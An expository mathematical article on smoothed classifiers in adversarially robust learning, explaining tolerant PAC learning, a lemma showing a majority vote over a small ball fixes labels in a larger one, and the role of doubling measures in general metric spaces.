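# Smoothed classifiers in robust learning: when a majority vote over a ball guarantees stable labels

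## What is a smoothed classifier, and what does it mean to certify a label?

A smoothed classifier labels each point by a local majority vote. It starts from an ordinary trained classifier, called the base classifier. To label a point x, it evaluates the base classifier throughout a small region around x and returns the label that covers more of that region. Machine learning researchers use smoothed classifiers to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They hope the vote will override a few small areas near x where the base classifier is wrong. This can be proved when the space satisfies a certain geometric condition, and a vote over a small ball can then guarantee that the label stays the same throughout a much larger one.

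### Balls, perturbations and robust loss

The inputs come from a metric space, which is a set X with a distance between any two of its points. The ball of radius r around x contains every point within distance r of x. If an image is represented as a list of pixel intensities, two common distances are the Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, and the largest change in any single pixel, written ℓ∞. Other distances can encode rotations or added fog, which is one reason to work with metric spaces in general. A binary classifier is a function h that gives every point of X the label 0 or 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use the example of medical images, with 1 for a scan that shows a certain abnormality and 0 for one that does not.

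An adversary can usually change a neural network's answer on a correctly classified image by altering the image too slightly for the eye to notice (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Ordinary accuracy does not measure this weakness, because it counts mistakes only on unaltered inputs. Robust loss also counts mistakes on altered inputs. Let the actual perturbation set U(x) be the set of points that an adversary may substitute for x, usually the ball of radius r around x. For an example x with label y, the robust loss of a classifier h is 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the data, it is the probability that the adversary can make h misclassify a random example.

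This measure is harsh because a single bad point in U(x) counts as much as a ball full of them. Smoothing exploits the fact that a single bad point barely affects a majority vote.

Robust loss also combines two kinds of failure, which *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) separates. Either h is wrong at x itself, or h changes its label somewhere in U(x), or both. A classifier that answers 1 everywhere never fails in the second way, but it is wrong on every example whose label is 0. The definition also compares h(z) with y, the label of x, rather than with the true label of z, so if the true label changes inside U(x), even a perfect classifier has positive robust loss. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) reproduces pairs of images in which a small perturbation does change what the picture shows, and argues that such a perturbation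 should not count as adversarial.

### The vote on a line

Let W(x) be the smoothing set, a region around x over which the vote runs. The smoothed classifier h̄ has this definition, which comes from Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*:

h̄(x) = 1 if h gives label 1 to at least half of W(x), and h̄(x) = 0 otherwise.

"Half" refers to length on a line, area in the plane, and volume in higher dimensions. A tie goes to label 1. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so fixing h also fixes h̄.

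Suppose the true label is 1 at every point of a line, and h outputs 1 everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.5, where it outputs 0. An adversary who can move the point x = 0 by up to 1 can move it to 0.45, so the robust loss at x = 0 is 1. The smoothed classifier instead takes a majority vote of h over the window W(x) from x − 0.2 to x + 0.2. h is wrong on at most 0.1 of each window's length of 0.4, so label 1 wins every vote with at least three quarters of the window. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs 1 everywhere, and the robust loss at x = 0 falls to 0.

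On a line, the width of the window determines whether the vote corrects all of an isolated wrong interval or none of it. Suppose the interval has length w and the window reaches a distance s to either side. If w is at most s, the interval never fills more than half of a window, so the vote corrects all of it. If w is greater than s, the vote corrects nothing inside the interval. Even at a point just inside the left end, the interval covers the whole right half of the window and a little of the left half, which is a majority.

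The vote would come out the same if the true label were 0 between 0.4 and 0.5 and h had learned this correctly, so smoothing would replace a correct label with a wrong one. Smoothing removes thin features of h, whether or not they are errors.

### Three sets and a tolerance

The theory also uses a third region, the reference perturbation set V(x), which is larger than U(x). The classifier that the learner is compared with must be correct throughout V(x). When the three sets are balls, a single number γ > 0, called the tolerance, relates their radii.

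| Set | Usual choice | Role |
|---|---|---|
| U(x), actual perturbation set | ball of radius r | points that an adversary may substitute for x |
| W(x), smoothing set | ball of radius γr | region over which the vote runs |
| V(x), reference perturbation set | ball of radius (1+γ)r | points on which the competing hypothesis must be right |

A step of at most r followed by a step of at most γr ends within (1+γ)r of the start, so for every z in U(x), the smoothing set W(z) lies inside V(x). However the adversary perturbs x within U(x), the vote uses only h's labels for points in V(x). In the example above, r = 1 and γ = 0.2, so V(0) runs from −1.2 to 1.2, and h is wrong on about 4% of it.

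Now let H be a hypothesis class, a set of classifiers that serves as the benchmark. A tolerant learner must output a classifier that satisfies

robust loss of the output on U ≤ lowest robust loss on V within H + ε,

where ε is a small error that the user chooses. The ordinary robust goal has U on both sides. Since V(x) contains U(x), robust loss on V is never smaller than robust loss on U, and the tolerant goal is the easier one. With γ = 0.1, the learner must withstand shifts of size r, but it competes only with what H can achieve against shifts of size 1.1r.

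Ashtiani and colleagues (2023) justify the easier goal by arguing that people believe small perturbations should not change the label, but don't know precisely what "small" means. Exact robust learning then requires near-optimal performance against a target chosen "somewhat arbitrarily".

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) identifies the choice of norm and radius as the main difficulty, because nobody knows how to guarantee that every image in the resulting region keeps its class. One early proposal was to let each pixel change by less than the pixel precision, which is 1/255 of the intensity range in an 8-bit image. In 2019, the customary radius on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 16/255. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an attack at that radius that removes the curb from a picture of a bobsled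 and adds faint shapes to the white background. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes human trials in which people spotted most perturbed images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255.

People can notice that a picture has been altered and still recognize what it shows, so the human trials do not prove that 8/255 is too large a radius for stable labels. They do show that the number is a convention. Proposed radii differ by a factor of sixteen, so accepting a tolerance of 10% gives up little. This argument does not apply when something outside the model fixes the radius exactly, such as a sensor's known error bound.

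In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) measure how much tolerance weakens the guarantee by taking the lowest robust loss within H on the larger balls, V, and subtracting the lowest robust loss within H on the smaller balls, U. The difference is zero if some hypothesis in H does as well on the larger balls as the best one does on the smaller balls.

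Tolerance was first introduced for a different purpose. In their 2020 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues asked how an outside auditor could estimate a classifier's robust loss by querying only its labels. Suppose the classifier splits the plane along a straight line and the adversary's set is a disc of radius 1. No fixed number of queries can settle whether the line cuts the disc, because the line may cut off a sliver too thin to contain any query point. The problem becomes solvable if the auditor may give either answer when the line reaches only the ring between radius 1 and radius 1+γ. The auditor can then query the disc's centre and the corners of a regular polygon whose outline fits inside the ring. For γ = 0.1, eight corners are enough.

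### What a learner has to achieve

The guarantees for smoothing come from the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution and outputs a classifier. The learner PAC-learns a class H of classifiers if, for any positive ε and δ, some number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution, to bring its loss within ε of the best loss in H with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such number is the sample complexity. A convenient class is the set of thresholds on a line, where each threshold t gives label 1 to the points left of t and label 0 to the rest.

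The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so v = 1 for thresholds. For ordinary loss, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when v is finite.

The standard method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the training examples. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) picks one with the fewest robust errors, where a training example counts as an error if the adversary can move it to a point that the hypothesis mislabels. A two-point example from the 2023 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues shows the difference. Half of the data is at −1 with label 1, half is at 1 with label 0, and the adversary can move a point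 by any distance less than 1. ERM may return the threshold t = 0.7, which makes no training errors. The adversary can then move the point at 1 to 0.5, where it is mislabeled, so the robust loss is 1/2. RERM must return t = 0, the only threshold with no robust errors. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training, the common practice of fitting a network to perturbed copies of its training data, as a heuristic for RERM.

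In the realizable setting, the theorem assumes that some hypothesis in H has zero loss. In the agnostic setting, it makes no such assumption, and the learner only has to come close to the lowest loss in H. For tolerant learning, "realizable" means zero robust loss on V, which is a stronger assumption than zero robust loss on U. The two-point example satisfies the weaker assumption but not the stronger one. For any γ > 0, the enlarged balls around −1 and 1 overlap, so no classifier can be right on both, and the lowest robust loss on V rises from 0 to 1/2. The guarantee for a tolerant learner is then a robust loss of at most 1/2 + ε, which is nearly worthless here. If the points are farther apart, at −1.5 and 1.5, and γ = 0.2, the enlarged balls end at −0.3 and 0.3, and any threshold between those values has zero robust loss on V.

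A learner is proper if its output always belongs to H. Smoothing the output can take it outside H. Smoothing a threshold on a line changes at most the label of the boundary point. But if each hypothesis in H labels a single point 1 and every other point 0, the vote returns 0 everywhere, because a single point has zero length, and the classifier that always returns 0 is not in H. Leaving H is not in itself a defect, because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some classes of VC dimension 1 no proper learner achieves robust learning.

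Until 2026, sample size was a second argument for tolerance. The best general bounds for exact robust learning could grow exponentially with v, while the tolerant bounds grew about linearly. Montasser then proved a linear bound without tolerance in the realizable setting, and Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that in both settings exact robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. These results remove the sample-size argument but don't affect the argument that the radius is arbitrary.

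### Two meanings of "certify"

People use the word "certify" for two different achievements, and much confusion about smoothing comes from running them together.

One way to certify a label is to prove a theorem with a premise about the base classifier. For smoothing, the theorem is that if h gives label y to nearly all of V(x), then h̄ gives label y to every point of U(x). This requires no sampling, and if the premise holds, the conclusion is certain. The premise is hard to check because it depends on the exact share of V(x) that h labels y, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. A proof about a learning algorithm avoids this computation by showing that the premise holds for most x, without identifying which ones.

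The other is a check on one particular test point. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, a 2020 paper, describes the task as verifying that a classifier's prediction at a given point stays the same under every perturbation in a given neighbourhood. Cohen and colleagues do this for a smoothed classifier, with Gaussian noise in place of a ball. Their procedure runs the base classifier on many random points around x and counts the labels. If one label leads clearly enough, the procedure returns that label and a radius; otherwise it abstains. Because the result depends on a random sample, it can be wrong, so the user sets a failure probability α. With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure either abstains or returns a label that the smoothed classifier gives to every point within the radius. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may still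 have adversarial examples very close to x.

A certified label, in the second sense, is only a label that stays constant within the given radius. The procedure does not use the true label of x, so a classifier that outputs 1 everywhere would pass the check on every test point, including those whose label is 0, at any radius the sample size allows. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of a labelled test set on which the prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius. On ImageNet, they reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that was correct on 67% of unaltered images. A user with a new image has no true label to check against, and can learn from the certificate only that a small change will not flip the prediction.

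The theorem guarantees correctness only if the y in its premise is the true label of x. In that case, h̄ is correct throughout U(x), meaning its robust loss at x is 0. If y is just the label h predicts most often around x, the theorem guarantees only that h̄ gives the same label throughout U(x), and that label may be wrong.

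## Why does a vote over a small ball fix the label throughout a larger region?

The smoothed classifier is wrong at a point z only if the base classifier h is wrong on at least half of the smoothing set around z. If h is wrong on less than half of that set for every z near x, the smoothed classifier is correct at whichever z the adversary picks. In 2023, Ashtiani and colleagues formalized this as a lemma about balls in a metric space. The argument works for any three suitably related sets, so it is easiest to state in that form.

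### The lemma

Fix a point x and a label y, and call h wrong at a point if it gives that point a label other than y. Let μ be the measure that determines how large a set is, such as length, area or volume. Assume that for every z in U(x):

1. the smoothing set W(z) lies inside V(x), and
2. W(z) makes up at least a share ρ of V(x), so that μ(W(z)) ≥ ρ · μ(V(x)).

By the lemma, if h is wrong on less than ρ/2 of V(x), the smoothed classifier h̄ gives label y to every point of U(x).

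For balls, the first assumption follows from the triangle inequality, because a step of at most r from x followed by a step of at most γr stays in V(x). Every label counted in the vote at z therefore comes from a point in V(x), where the premise limits the errors.

Now let E be the part of V(x) where h is wrong. The vote at z depends on how much of E falls inside W(z), and nothing in the premise says where E is. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, in which all of E lies inside W(z). Even then,

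share of W(z) on which h is wrong ≤ μ(E) / μ(W(z)) < (ρ/2) · μ(V(x)) / (ρ · μ(V(x))) = 1/2.

Label y wins the vote at z with more than half of W(z), so the tie-breaking rule is never needed. This bound holds for every z in U(x), including the one the adversary chooses.

More generally, the same calculation shows that if h is wrong on a share e of V(x), it is wrong on at most e/ρ of any smoothing set. For example, when ρ is 1/4, an error share of 5% in V(x) limits the error share in any one vote to 20%.

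Without shares, the condition is that the errors in V(x) must total less than half the size of the smallest smoothing set. In the previous section's example on the line, each window had length 0.4, so the lemma allows errors with a total length of less than 0.2. It would still apply if h were wrong on ten separate intervals of length 0.015, wherever they lay.

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues used the argument in reverse. If h̄ is wrong at even one point of U(x), then h must be wrong on at least ρ/2 of V(x). Any sample can miss a single point where h is wrong, but an error of h̄ at one point implies a whole region where h is wrong, which a sample has a fair chance of hitting.

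### Why the limit cannot be higher

The threshold ρ/2 cannot be raised. Suppose the correct label is 0 and z is a point in U(x) whose smoothing set W(z) makes up exactly a share ρ of V(x). Let h be wrong on exactly half of W(z), by volume, and right everywhere else, so that its errors fill exactly ρ/2 of V(x). The vote at z is then a tie, which goes to label 1, so h̄ is wrong at z. If the correct label is 1, a tie gives the correct label, so h must be wrong on slightly more than half of W(z) to make h̄ wrong at z.

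The vote can fail throughout a neighbourhood of z. Suppose the errors fill a ball with the same centre as W(z) and half its volume. In the plane, this ball is a disc with about 71% of the radius of W(z). If z moves by less than the remaining 29% of that radius, the smoothing disc still contains all the errors, and the vote is still tied. An adversary who can reach any point in that neighbourhood succeeds.

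### The limit in Euclidean space

In d-dimensional Euclidean space, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The smoothing ball has radius γr and the reference ball has radius (1+γ)r, so r cancels and the volume ratio is

ρ = (γ / (1+γ))^d.

In the plane with γ = 1, the reference disc is twice as wide as the smoothing disc, so it has four times the area and ρ = 1/4. This means h may be wrong on just under 1/8 of V(x). The table gives this limit for other cases. Its last column sets r = 1 and assumes that all the errors form a single ball, the arrangement most harmful to a single vote.

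| Dimension d | Tolerance γ | Volume ratio ρ | Errors must fill less than | A single wrong ball must have radius below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/12 of V(x) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,048 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 4 in 10^11 | about 2 in 10^11 | 0.093 |

In the last row, h may be wrong on only about two parts in a hundred billion of V(x), because a ball of radius 0.1 is a tiny part of a ball of radius 1.1 in ten dimensions. The last column shows that h may still be wrong throughout a ball of radius 0.093, which is close to the smoothing ball's radius of 0.1.

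The limit also assumes the worst possible placement of the errors. In the setting of the last row, suppose h is wrong on a flat layer of thickness 0.04 through the middle of V(x). The layer fills about 4.7% of V(x), more than two billion times the limit, but it never covers half of a smoothing ball, so every vote in U(x) is still correct. If the errors were spread finely and evenly through V(x), h could be wrong on 40% of it and every vote would still be correct. The lemma does not account for such arrangements because its premise gives only the total amount of error. More information about the shape of the errors would make it possible to prove more, but a guarantee on a learning algorithm's average error provides only the total.

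A larger tolerance γ raises the fraction of V(x) on which h may be wrong. In ten dimensions with γ = 10, that fraction is 19%. But the smoothing ball is then ten times as wide as the region in which the adversary can move, and h has to be right on most of a ball eleven times as wide as that region.

When γ is below 1, the region of guaranteed labels is wider than the ball over which the vote runs. With γ = 0.1, it is ten times as wide. A vote over a ball of radius 0.1 uses no information from distance 1, so the guarantee at that distance must come from the premise that h is right on nearly all of a ball of radius 1.1. The vote strengthens "nearly all" to "all", but the guarantee no longer covers the outer shell of V(x), where a smoothing ball may extend beyond the region the premise covers.

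### A clear majority, and Property 1

In the published lemma, Ashtiani and colleagues make the stricter assumption that h is wrong on at most ρ/3 of V(x), where ρ is their lower bound on the volume ratio. Dividing by ρ as before shows that h is then wrong on at most a third of every smoothing set, so the correct label wins every vote by at least two to one.

This margin matters in practice because the smoothed classifier computes the vote by taking the majority among random points of W(z). If the true split is two to one, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 83 points are enough to find the right majority with probability 99%. For a split of 51 to 49, the same bound gives about 23,000 points. Under the ρ/2 limit the split can be closer still, and no fixed number of points is enough. The 99% applies when the adversary chooses z before the classifier draws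 its sample. An adversary who could see the sample first might find a z where the sample's majority is wrong.

For the rest of their analysis, the 2023 paper packs the lemma into an assumption called Property 1, which mentions neither balls nor distances. Choose a number β between 0 and 1/2. The sets U, V and W have Property 1 if the following holds for every classifier h, every point x and every label y: whenever h gives label y to at least 1 − β of V(x), h̄ gives label y to all of U(x). Property 1 says nothing about any particular classifier, so once someone has verified it for a choice of sets, it applies to whatever a learner produces. By the lemma, any β below ρ/2 will do. The paper uses

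β = (1/3) · (γ/(1+γ))^(ζd)

for balls in a metric space with doubling dimension d. The constant ζ depends on the kind of space and equals 1 in Euclidean space. In other spaces, the bound relies on a doubling measure, which keeps the mass of a ball from growing too fast as its radius increases.

The general form is useful when the adversary cannot move in every direction. For example, if points lie in the plane, the adversary might be able to shift x only left or right, by up to 1. If the smoothing set is a disc of radius 0.5, the first assumption requires V(x) to contain every disc of that size centred on a point the adversary can reach. The smallest such set is a rectangle 2 long and 1 high with a half-disc at each end. Its area is about 2.79 and the smoothing disc's is about 0.79, so ρ is about 0.28. This means h may be wrong on up to about 14% of V(x), compared with 1/18, or about 5.6%,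 when the adversary can move up to 1 in any direction.

Ashtiani and colleagues (2025) construct V(x) in the same way, as the union of the smoothing sets W(z) for all z in U(x). This is the best choice for the lemma because any larger V(x) would make ρ smaller and would also involve the behaviour of h at points that no vote uses.

### The premise is weaker than robustness

The premise allows errors that would make h fail under the usual definition of robust loss, even an error at x itself. Researchers had studied this kind of condition separately from smoothing. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines *probabilistic robustness* as being right on all but a chosen share of the perturbations of x. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) extended the definition to arbitrary perturbation sets and arbitrary measures on them in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*.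 In these terms, the lemma is that if h is probabilistically robust on V(x), with a permitted error share below ρ/2, then h̄ is robust on U(x) in the ordinary worst-case sense.

An example shows how much weaker the premise is than zero robust loss on V. Suppose half of the data is at −1.1 with label 1 and half is at 1.1 with label 0, with r = 1 and γ = 0.2. The reference intervals are then [−2.3, 0.1] and [−0.1, 2.3], which overlap, so no classifier can be correct throughout both. A classifier with its threshold at 0, which gives label 1 to the left and label 0 to the right, makes errors in each interval, so its robust loss on V is 1, the worst possible value. But the errors in each interval cover a length of 0.1 out of 2.4, a share of 1/24, which is below the limit of 1/12. The lemma therefore applies at both points, and the robust loss of h̄ on U is 0.

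Smoothing cannot resolve the conflict when two data points with different labels are so close that their sets U overlap. The premise cannot hold at both points, because h̄ would have to give both labels to any point in the overlap.

Probabilistic robustness is also not always easy to learn. For every permitted error share below 1, Raman and colleagues constructed a hypothesis class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner, meaning one that must pick a hypothesis from the class, can learn under this loss. Their perturbation sets are ordinary balls with uniform measure, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual choice of sets. Some hypothesis in the class meets the requirement perfectly, but with any fixed number of examples, a proper learner can end up choosing one that fails on more than an eighth of the data.

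This does not rule out tolerant learning, because the two goals compare the learner with different competitors. When the permitted share of errors is positive, the good hypothesis in their construction is wrong on exactly that share of each ball, so any further error counts as a failure. Tolerant learning in the realizable setting assumes a competitor that is right on all of V(x). The learner can then use the whole allowance of ρ/2 for its own mistakes, and some simple training methods stay within it for most x.

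### A unanimous vote at x is not enough

The vote at x does not by itself guarantee the same label throughout U(x), even if h gives the same label to every point of W(x). Votes at other points of U(x) also depend on how h labels points outside W(x), which the vote at x does not include.

Let r = 1 and γ = 0.5 in the plane, and suppose the correct label is 1. Let h output 1 within distance 0.5 of x and 0 everywhere else. The vote at x is then unanimous for label 1. As z moves away from x, its smoothing disc overlaps less with the disc where h is right. Two equal discs share half of their area when their centres are about 0.81 radii apart, which here is a distance of 0.40. Beyond that distance label 0 wins, and the adversary can move x by up to 1. This does not contradict the lemma, because h is wrong on 8/9 of V(x), which exceeds the lemma's limit of 1/18.

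This h is the worst possible base classifier with a unanimous vote at x, so in the plane a unanimous vote guarantees the label only within 0.81 smoothing radii of x. The guaranteed distance is 1 smoothing radius on a line and about 0.41 in ten dimensions.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, worked out the corresponding limits for a vote over a cube. Let the cube extend a distance s from x along each coordinate, and let p be the share of it that has the winning label. If the adversary's change is measured by the sum of the changes to all coordinates (the ℓ1 distance), the prediction is safe up to s(2p − 1), which is only s even when the vote is unanimous (p = 1). If it is measured by the largest change to any one coordinate, a unanimous vote in ten dimensions guarantees only 0.13s. Lee and colleagues call the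 ℓ1 radius inadequate and attribute the problem to the noise being bounded. Gaussian noise can reach every point of the space, so its certified radius has no such limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes Gaussian smoothing as turning a probabilistic separation of the classes into a deterministic guarantee over an ℓ2 ball.

A second base classifier that outputs 1 everywhere has the same vote at x as the first, but no perturbation of any size can change its smoothed label. Any method that uses only the vote at x has to give both classifiers the same guarantee, which is the weaker of the two. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) describes certificates of this kind as using no information from outside the ball. Such a certificate has to assume that every point outside the ball has the opposite label. For a fixed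 ratio of step length to smoothing radius, the overlap between the original ball and the shifted one tends to zero as the dimension grows, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing, even for the constant classifier.

Ettedgui and colleagues propose probing the base classifier with additional noise distributions, such as uniform noise on larger balls, without changing the smoothed classifier. To see whether this could help with real models, they tested three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The classifiers had been trained with uniform noise on balls of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For each image, they compared the vote over the training ball with the vote over a ball 0.05 wider. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the correct label had a larger share of the wider ball than of the training ball. They prove that a certificate based on the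 smaller ball alone understates the true stability at such points.

The lemma also relies on a larger ball, but it requires much more than a rising share. A smoothing ball of radius 0.25 inside a reference ball of radius 0.30 corresponds to r = 0.05 and γ = 5. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the lemma would then require h to be wrong on less than about 3 parts in 10^244 of the larger ball. Sampling cannot establish this premise for an image, because even a million random points without an error would be consistent with an error share of one in a million.

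## Which spaces have balls that grow slowly enough?

The stability lemma requires every smoothing ball to hold at least a share ρ of the reference ball. In Euclidean space, that share follows from the radii alone. Ashtiani and colleagues (2023) wanted to cover other distances too, such as those in a feature space. In a general metric space, a ball can grow so fast with its radius that the smoothing ball holds almost none of the reference ball, and there may be no obvious way to measure a ball's size. Two conditions with similar names address these problems. Doubling dimension limits how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. A doubling measure limits how much mass a ball gains when its radius doubles.

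### Covering and mass

A metric space is doubling if, for some fixed number M, every ball can be covered by M balls of half its radius. *Bounded geometries, fractals, and low-distortion embeddings* (Gupta, Krauthgamer and Lee, 2003) calls the smallest such M the doubling constant and log2 M the doubling dimension. On a line, two intervals of half the length cover an interval, so the doubling dimension is 1. In the plane, it takes seven half-radius discs to cover a disc, so the doubling dimension is log2 7, or about 2.8. If distance in the plane is instead the larger of the two coordinate changes, balls are squares, and four squares of half the side length cover a square, so the doubling dimension is 2. *Fast Construction of Nets in Low Dimensional Metrics and Their Applications* (Har-Peled and Mendel) notes that the doubling dimension of d-dimensional Euclidean space is proportional to d.

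A measure μ is doubling if there is a constant C such that, for every point x and every radius s,

0 < μ(ball of radius 2s around x) ≤ C · μ(ball of radius s around x) < ∞.

For area in the plane, C = 4, and for volume in d dimensions, C = 2^d. *The Least Doubling Constant of a Metric Measure Space* (Soria and Tradacete, 2019) proves that no other measure on d-dimensional space has a smaller C.

Doubling dimension depends only on the distance, while the constant C also depends on the measure. A space with a low doubling dimension can have a measure that isn't doubling, such as the standard normal distribution on the line. Under this distribution, the interval from 8 to 12 is twice as wide as the interval from 9 to 11 but has about 5,500 times the mass. This ratio grows without limit farther from zero, so no constant C works.

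The lemma needs the condition on mass because a vote compares masses. The covering condition is often easier to check, and it holds whenever a doubling measure exists. To see why, choose points in a ball of radius s that are all more than s/2 apart, until no more fit. The balls of radius s/4 around these points don't overlap, and they all lie in the larger ball of radius 5s/4 with the original centre. Doubling a small ball's radius four times gives a ball of radius 4s, which contains the larger ball. Each small ball therefore has at least 1/C^4 of the larger ball's mass, so there are at most C^4 chosen points. Every point of the original ball is within s/2 of a chosen point, since otherwise another point would have fitted, so C^4 balls of half the radius cover it.

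### When does a doubling measure exist?

The converse is harder to prove and requires the space to be complete, meaning that every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The real line is complete, but the rational numbers are not, because the sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, ... approaches √2, which is not rational.

Luukkainen and Saksman (1998), in *Every complete doubling metric space carries a doubling measure*, proved that a complete metric space carries a doubling measure if and only if it is doubling. Vol'berg and Konyagin had proved this for compact spaces in the 1980s. A measure has growth exponent s if enlarging a ball's radius t times multiplies its mass by at most a constant times t^s. A space has growth exponent s if the enlarged ball can be covered by at most a constant times t^s balls of the original size. Luukkainen and Saksman also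 showed that the infimum of these exponents is the same for the space as for the measures on it. For the plane it is 2, although covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, and repeating that cover at each halving would give only the weaker exponent log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8.

Käenmäki, Suomala and Rajala (2010) give a short proof that constructs the measure in *Existence of Doubling Measures via Generalised Nested Cubes*. They divide the space into cells, divide each cell into smaller cells, and continue forever. One of the smaller cells has the same centre as its parent. Each of the others receives a small fixed fraction p of the parent's mass, and the central one keeps the rest. Because the space is doubling, the number of smaller cells in each parent is bounded, so p can be small enough to leave the central cell with positive mass.

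The last step is to show that neighbouring cells of the same size have similar masses. Tracing two neighbours upward eventually leads to a single larger cell that contains both. A central cell lies some distance from its parent's edge, so two neighbours on opposite sides of an edge cannot be inside central cells, except at the last few levels. At all other levels both masses shrink by the same factor p, so the final masses differ by a factor of at most 1/p^4.

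Completeness is needed because each infinite chain of nested cells must shrink to a point in the space. If that point were missing, no point in the space could carry the chain's mass.

The rationals show that the theorem fails without completeness. They are doubling, since three half-length intervals with rational centres cover any interval of rationals, but they carry no doubling measure. Suppose they had one with constant C. If x and y are rationals 2s apart, the balls of radius s around them don't overlap, and both lie in the ball of radius 4s around x. Doubling the radius of the ball around y twice makes it contain the ball around x, so the original ball around y has at least 1/C² of the mass of the ball around x. The ball of radius 4s around x therefore has at least 1 + 1/C² times the mass of the ball of radius s around x. This holds for arbitrarily small s, and as s shrinks to zero,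 the masses of both balls tend to the mass of the point x. That mass is then at least 1 + 1/C² times itself, so it must be zero. Since the rationals are countable, the whole space has mass zero, which contradicts the requirement that a doubling measure give every ball positive mass.

Saksman (1999), in *Remarks on the Nonexistence of Doubling Measures*, constructs a bounded region of the plane, the inside of a single closed curve, that carries no doubling measure. A doubling measure on the region would extend to a doubling measure on the region plus its boundary, with zero mass on the boundary. But Saksman makes the boundary so thick that every doubling measure on the closed region must assign positive mass to the boundary.

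The theorem needs the space to be complete, but this is seldom an obstacle in practice. The set of all images with intensities from 0 to 1 is complete because it is a closed subset of Euclidean space. Any finite set is also complete, such as the set of images that a computer can store. If a space is incomplete, adding the missing points does not always help. For example, completing the rationals gives the real line, but the rationals have mass zero under ordinary length, so every vote would be over points that the original classifier never labelled.

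### From the doubling constant to the volume ratio

A doubling measure with constant C gives a lower bound on ρ. Let α = (1+γ)/γ = 1 + 1/γ be the ratio of the reference ball's radius to the smoothing ball's.

Suppose first that the two balls have the same centre. Doubling the smaller radius ⌈log2 α⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up, makes it at least as large as the bigger radius. Each doubling multiplies the mass by at most C. With γ = 0.1, α is 11, and four doublings are enough because 2^4 = 16. The reference ball therefore has at most C^4 times the mass of the smoothing ball.

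In the lemma, however, V(x) is centred at x and W(z) at the adversary's point z, up to r away. Every point of V(x) is within (1+γ)r of x, and so within (2+γ)r of z. That is less than 2(1+γ)r, which is 2α times the radius of W(z). Moving the centre therefore costs at most a factor of 2 in the radius, or one more doubling:

μ(V(x)) ≤ C^k · μ(W(z)), where k = ⌈log2(2α)⌉.

To replace the rounded exponent with a smooth formula, note that α is greater than 1, so log2(2α) is greater than 1. Rounding up a number greater than 1 at most doubles it. This gives

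μ(V(x)) ≤ C^(2·log2(2α)) · μ(W(z)) = (2α)^(2·log2 C) · μ(W(z)).

The last step is to replace C with the doubling dimension d. By a quantitative form of the existence theorem, the measure can be chosen so that log2 C ≤ cd, where c is a universal constant. Hence

μ(V(x)) ≤ (2α)^(2cd) · μ(W(z)), and so ρ ≥ (2α)^(−2cd).

The 2023 paper prints the exponent as cd, but the proof needs 2cd to account for rounding up. Rounding up adds less than one doubling, so (4α)^(cd) is also a valid bound. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, because they concern only rates of growth and the paper never fixes the value of c. For γ up to 1, α is at least 2, so 2α ≤ α² and the corrected bound simplifies to ρ ≥ α^(−4cd). This matches the paper's simplified bound, ρ ≥ α^(−ζd), with ζ = 4c.

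In Euclidean space, ρ is exactly α^(−d), and comparing the general bound with this value shows how loose the bound is. The table uses ordinary volume, for which log2 C = d.

| Space and tolerance | Exact ρ | Bound from k whole doublings | Bound from the smooth formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, γ = 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Ten dimensions, γ = 0.1 | about 4 in 10^11 | about 9 in 10^16 | about 1 in 10^27 |

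Anyone who can compute ρ directly should do so.

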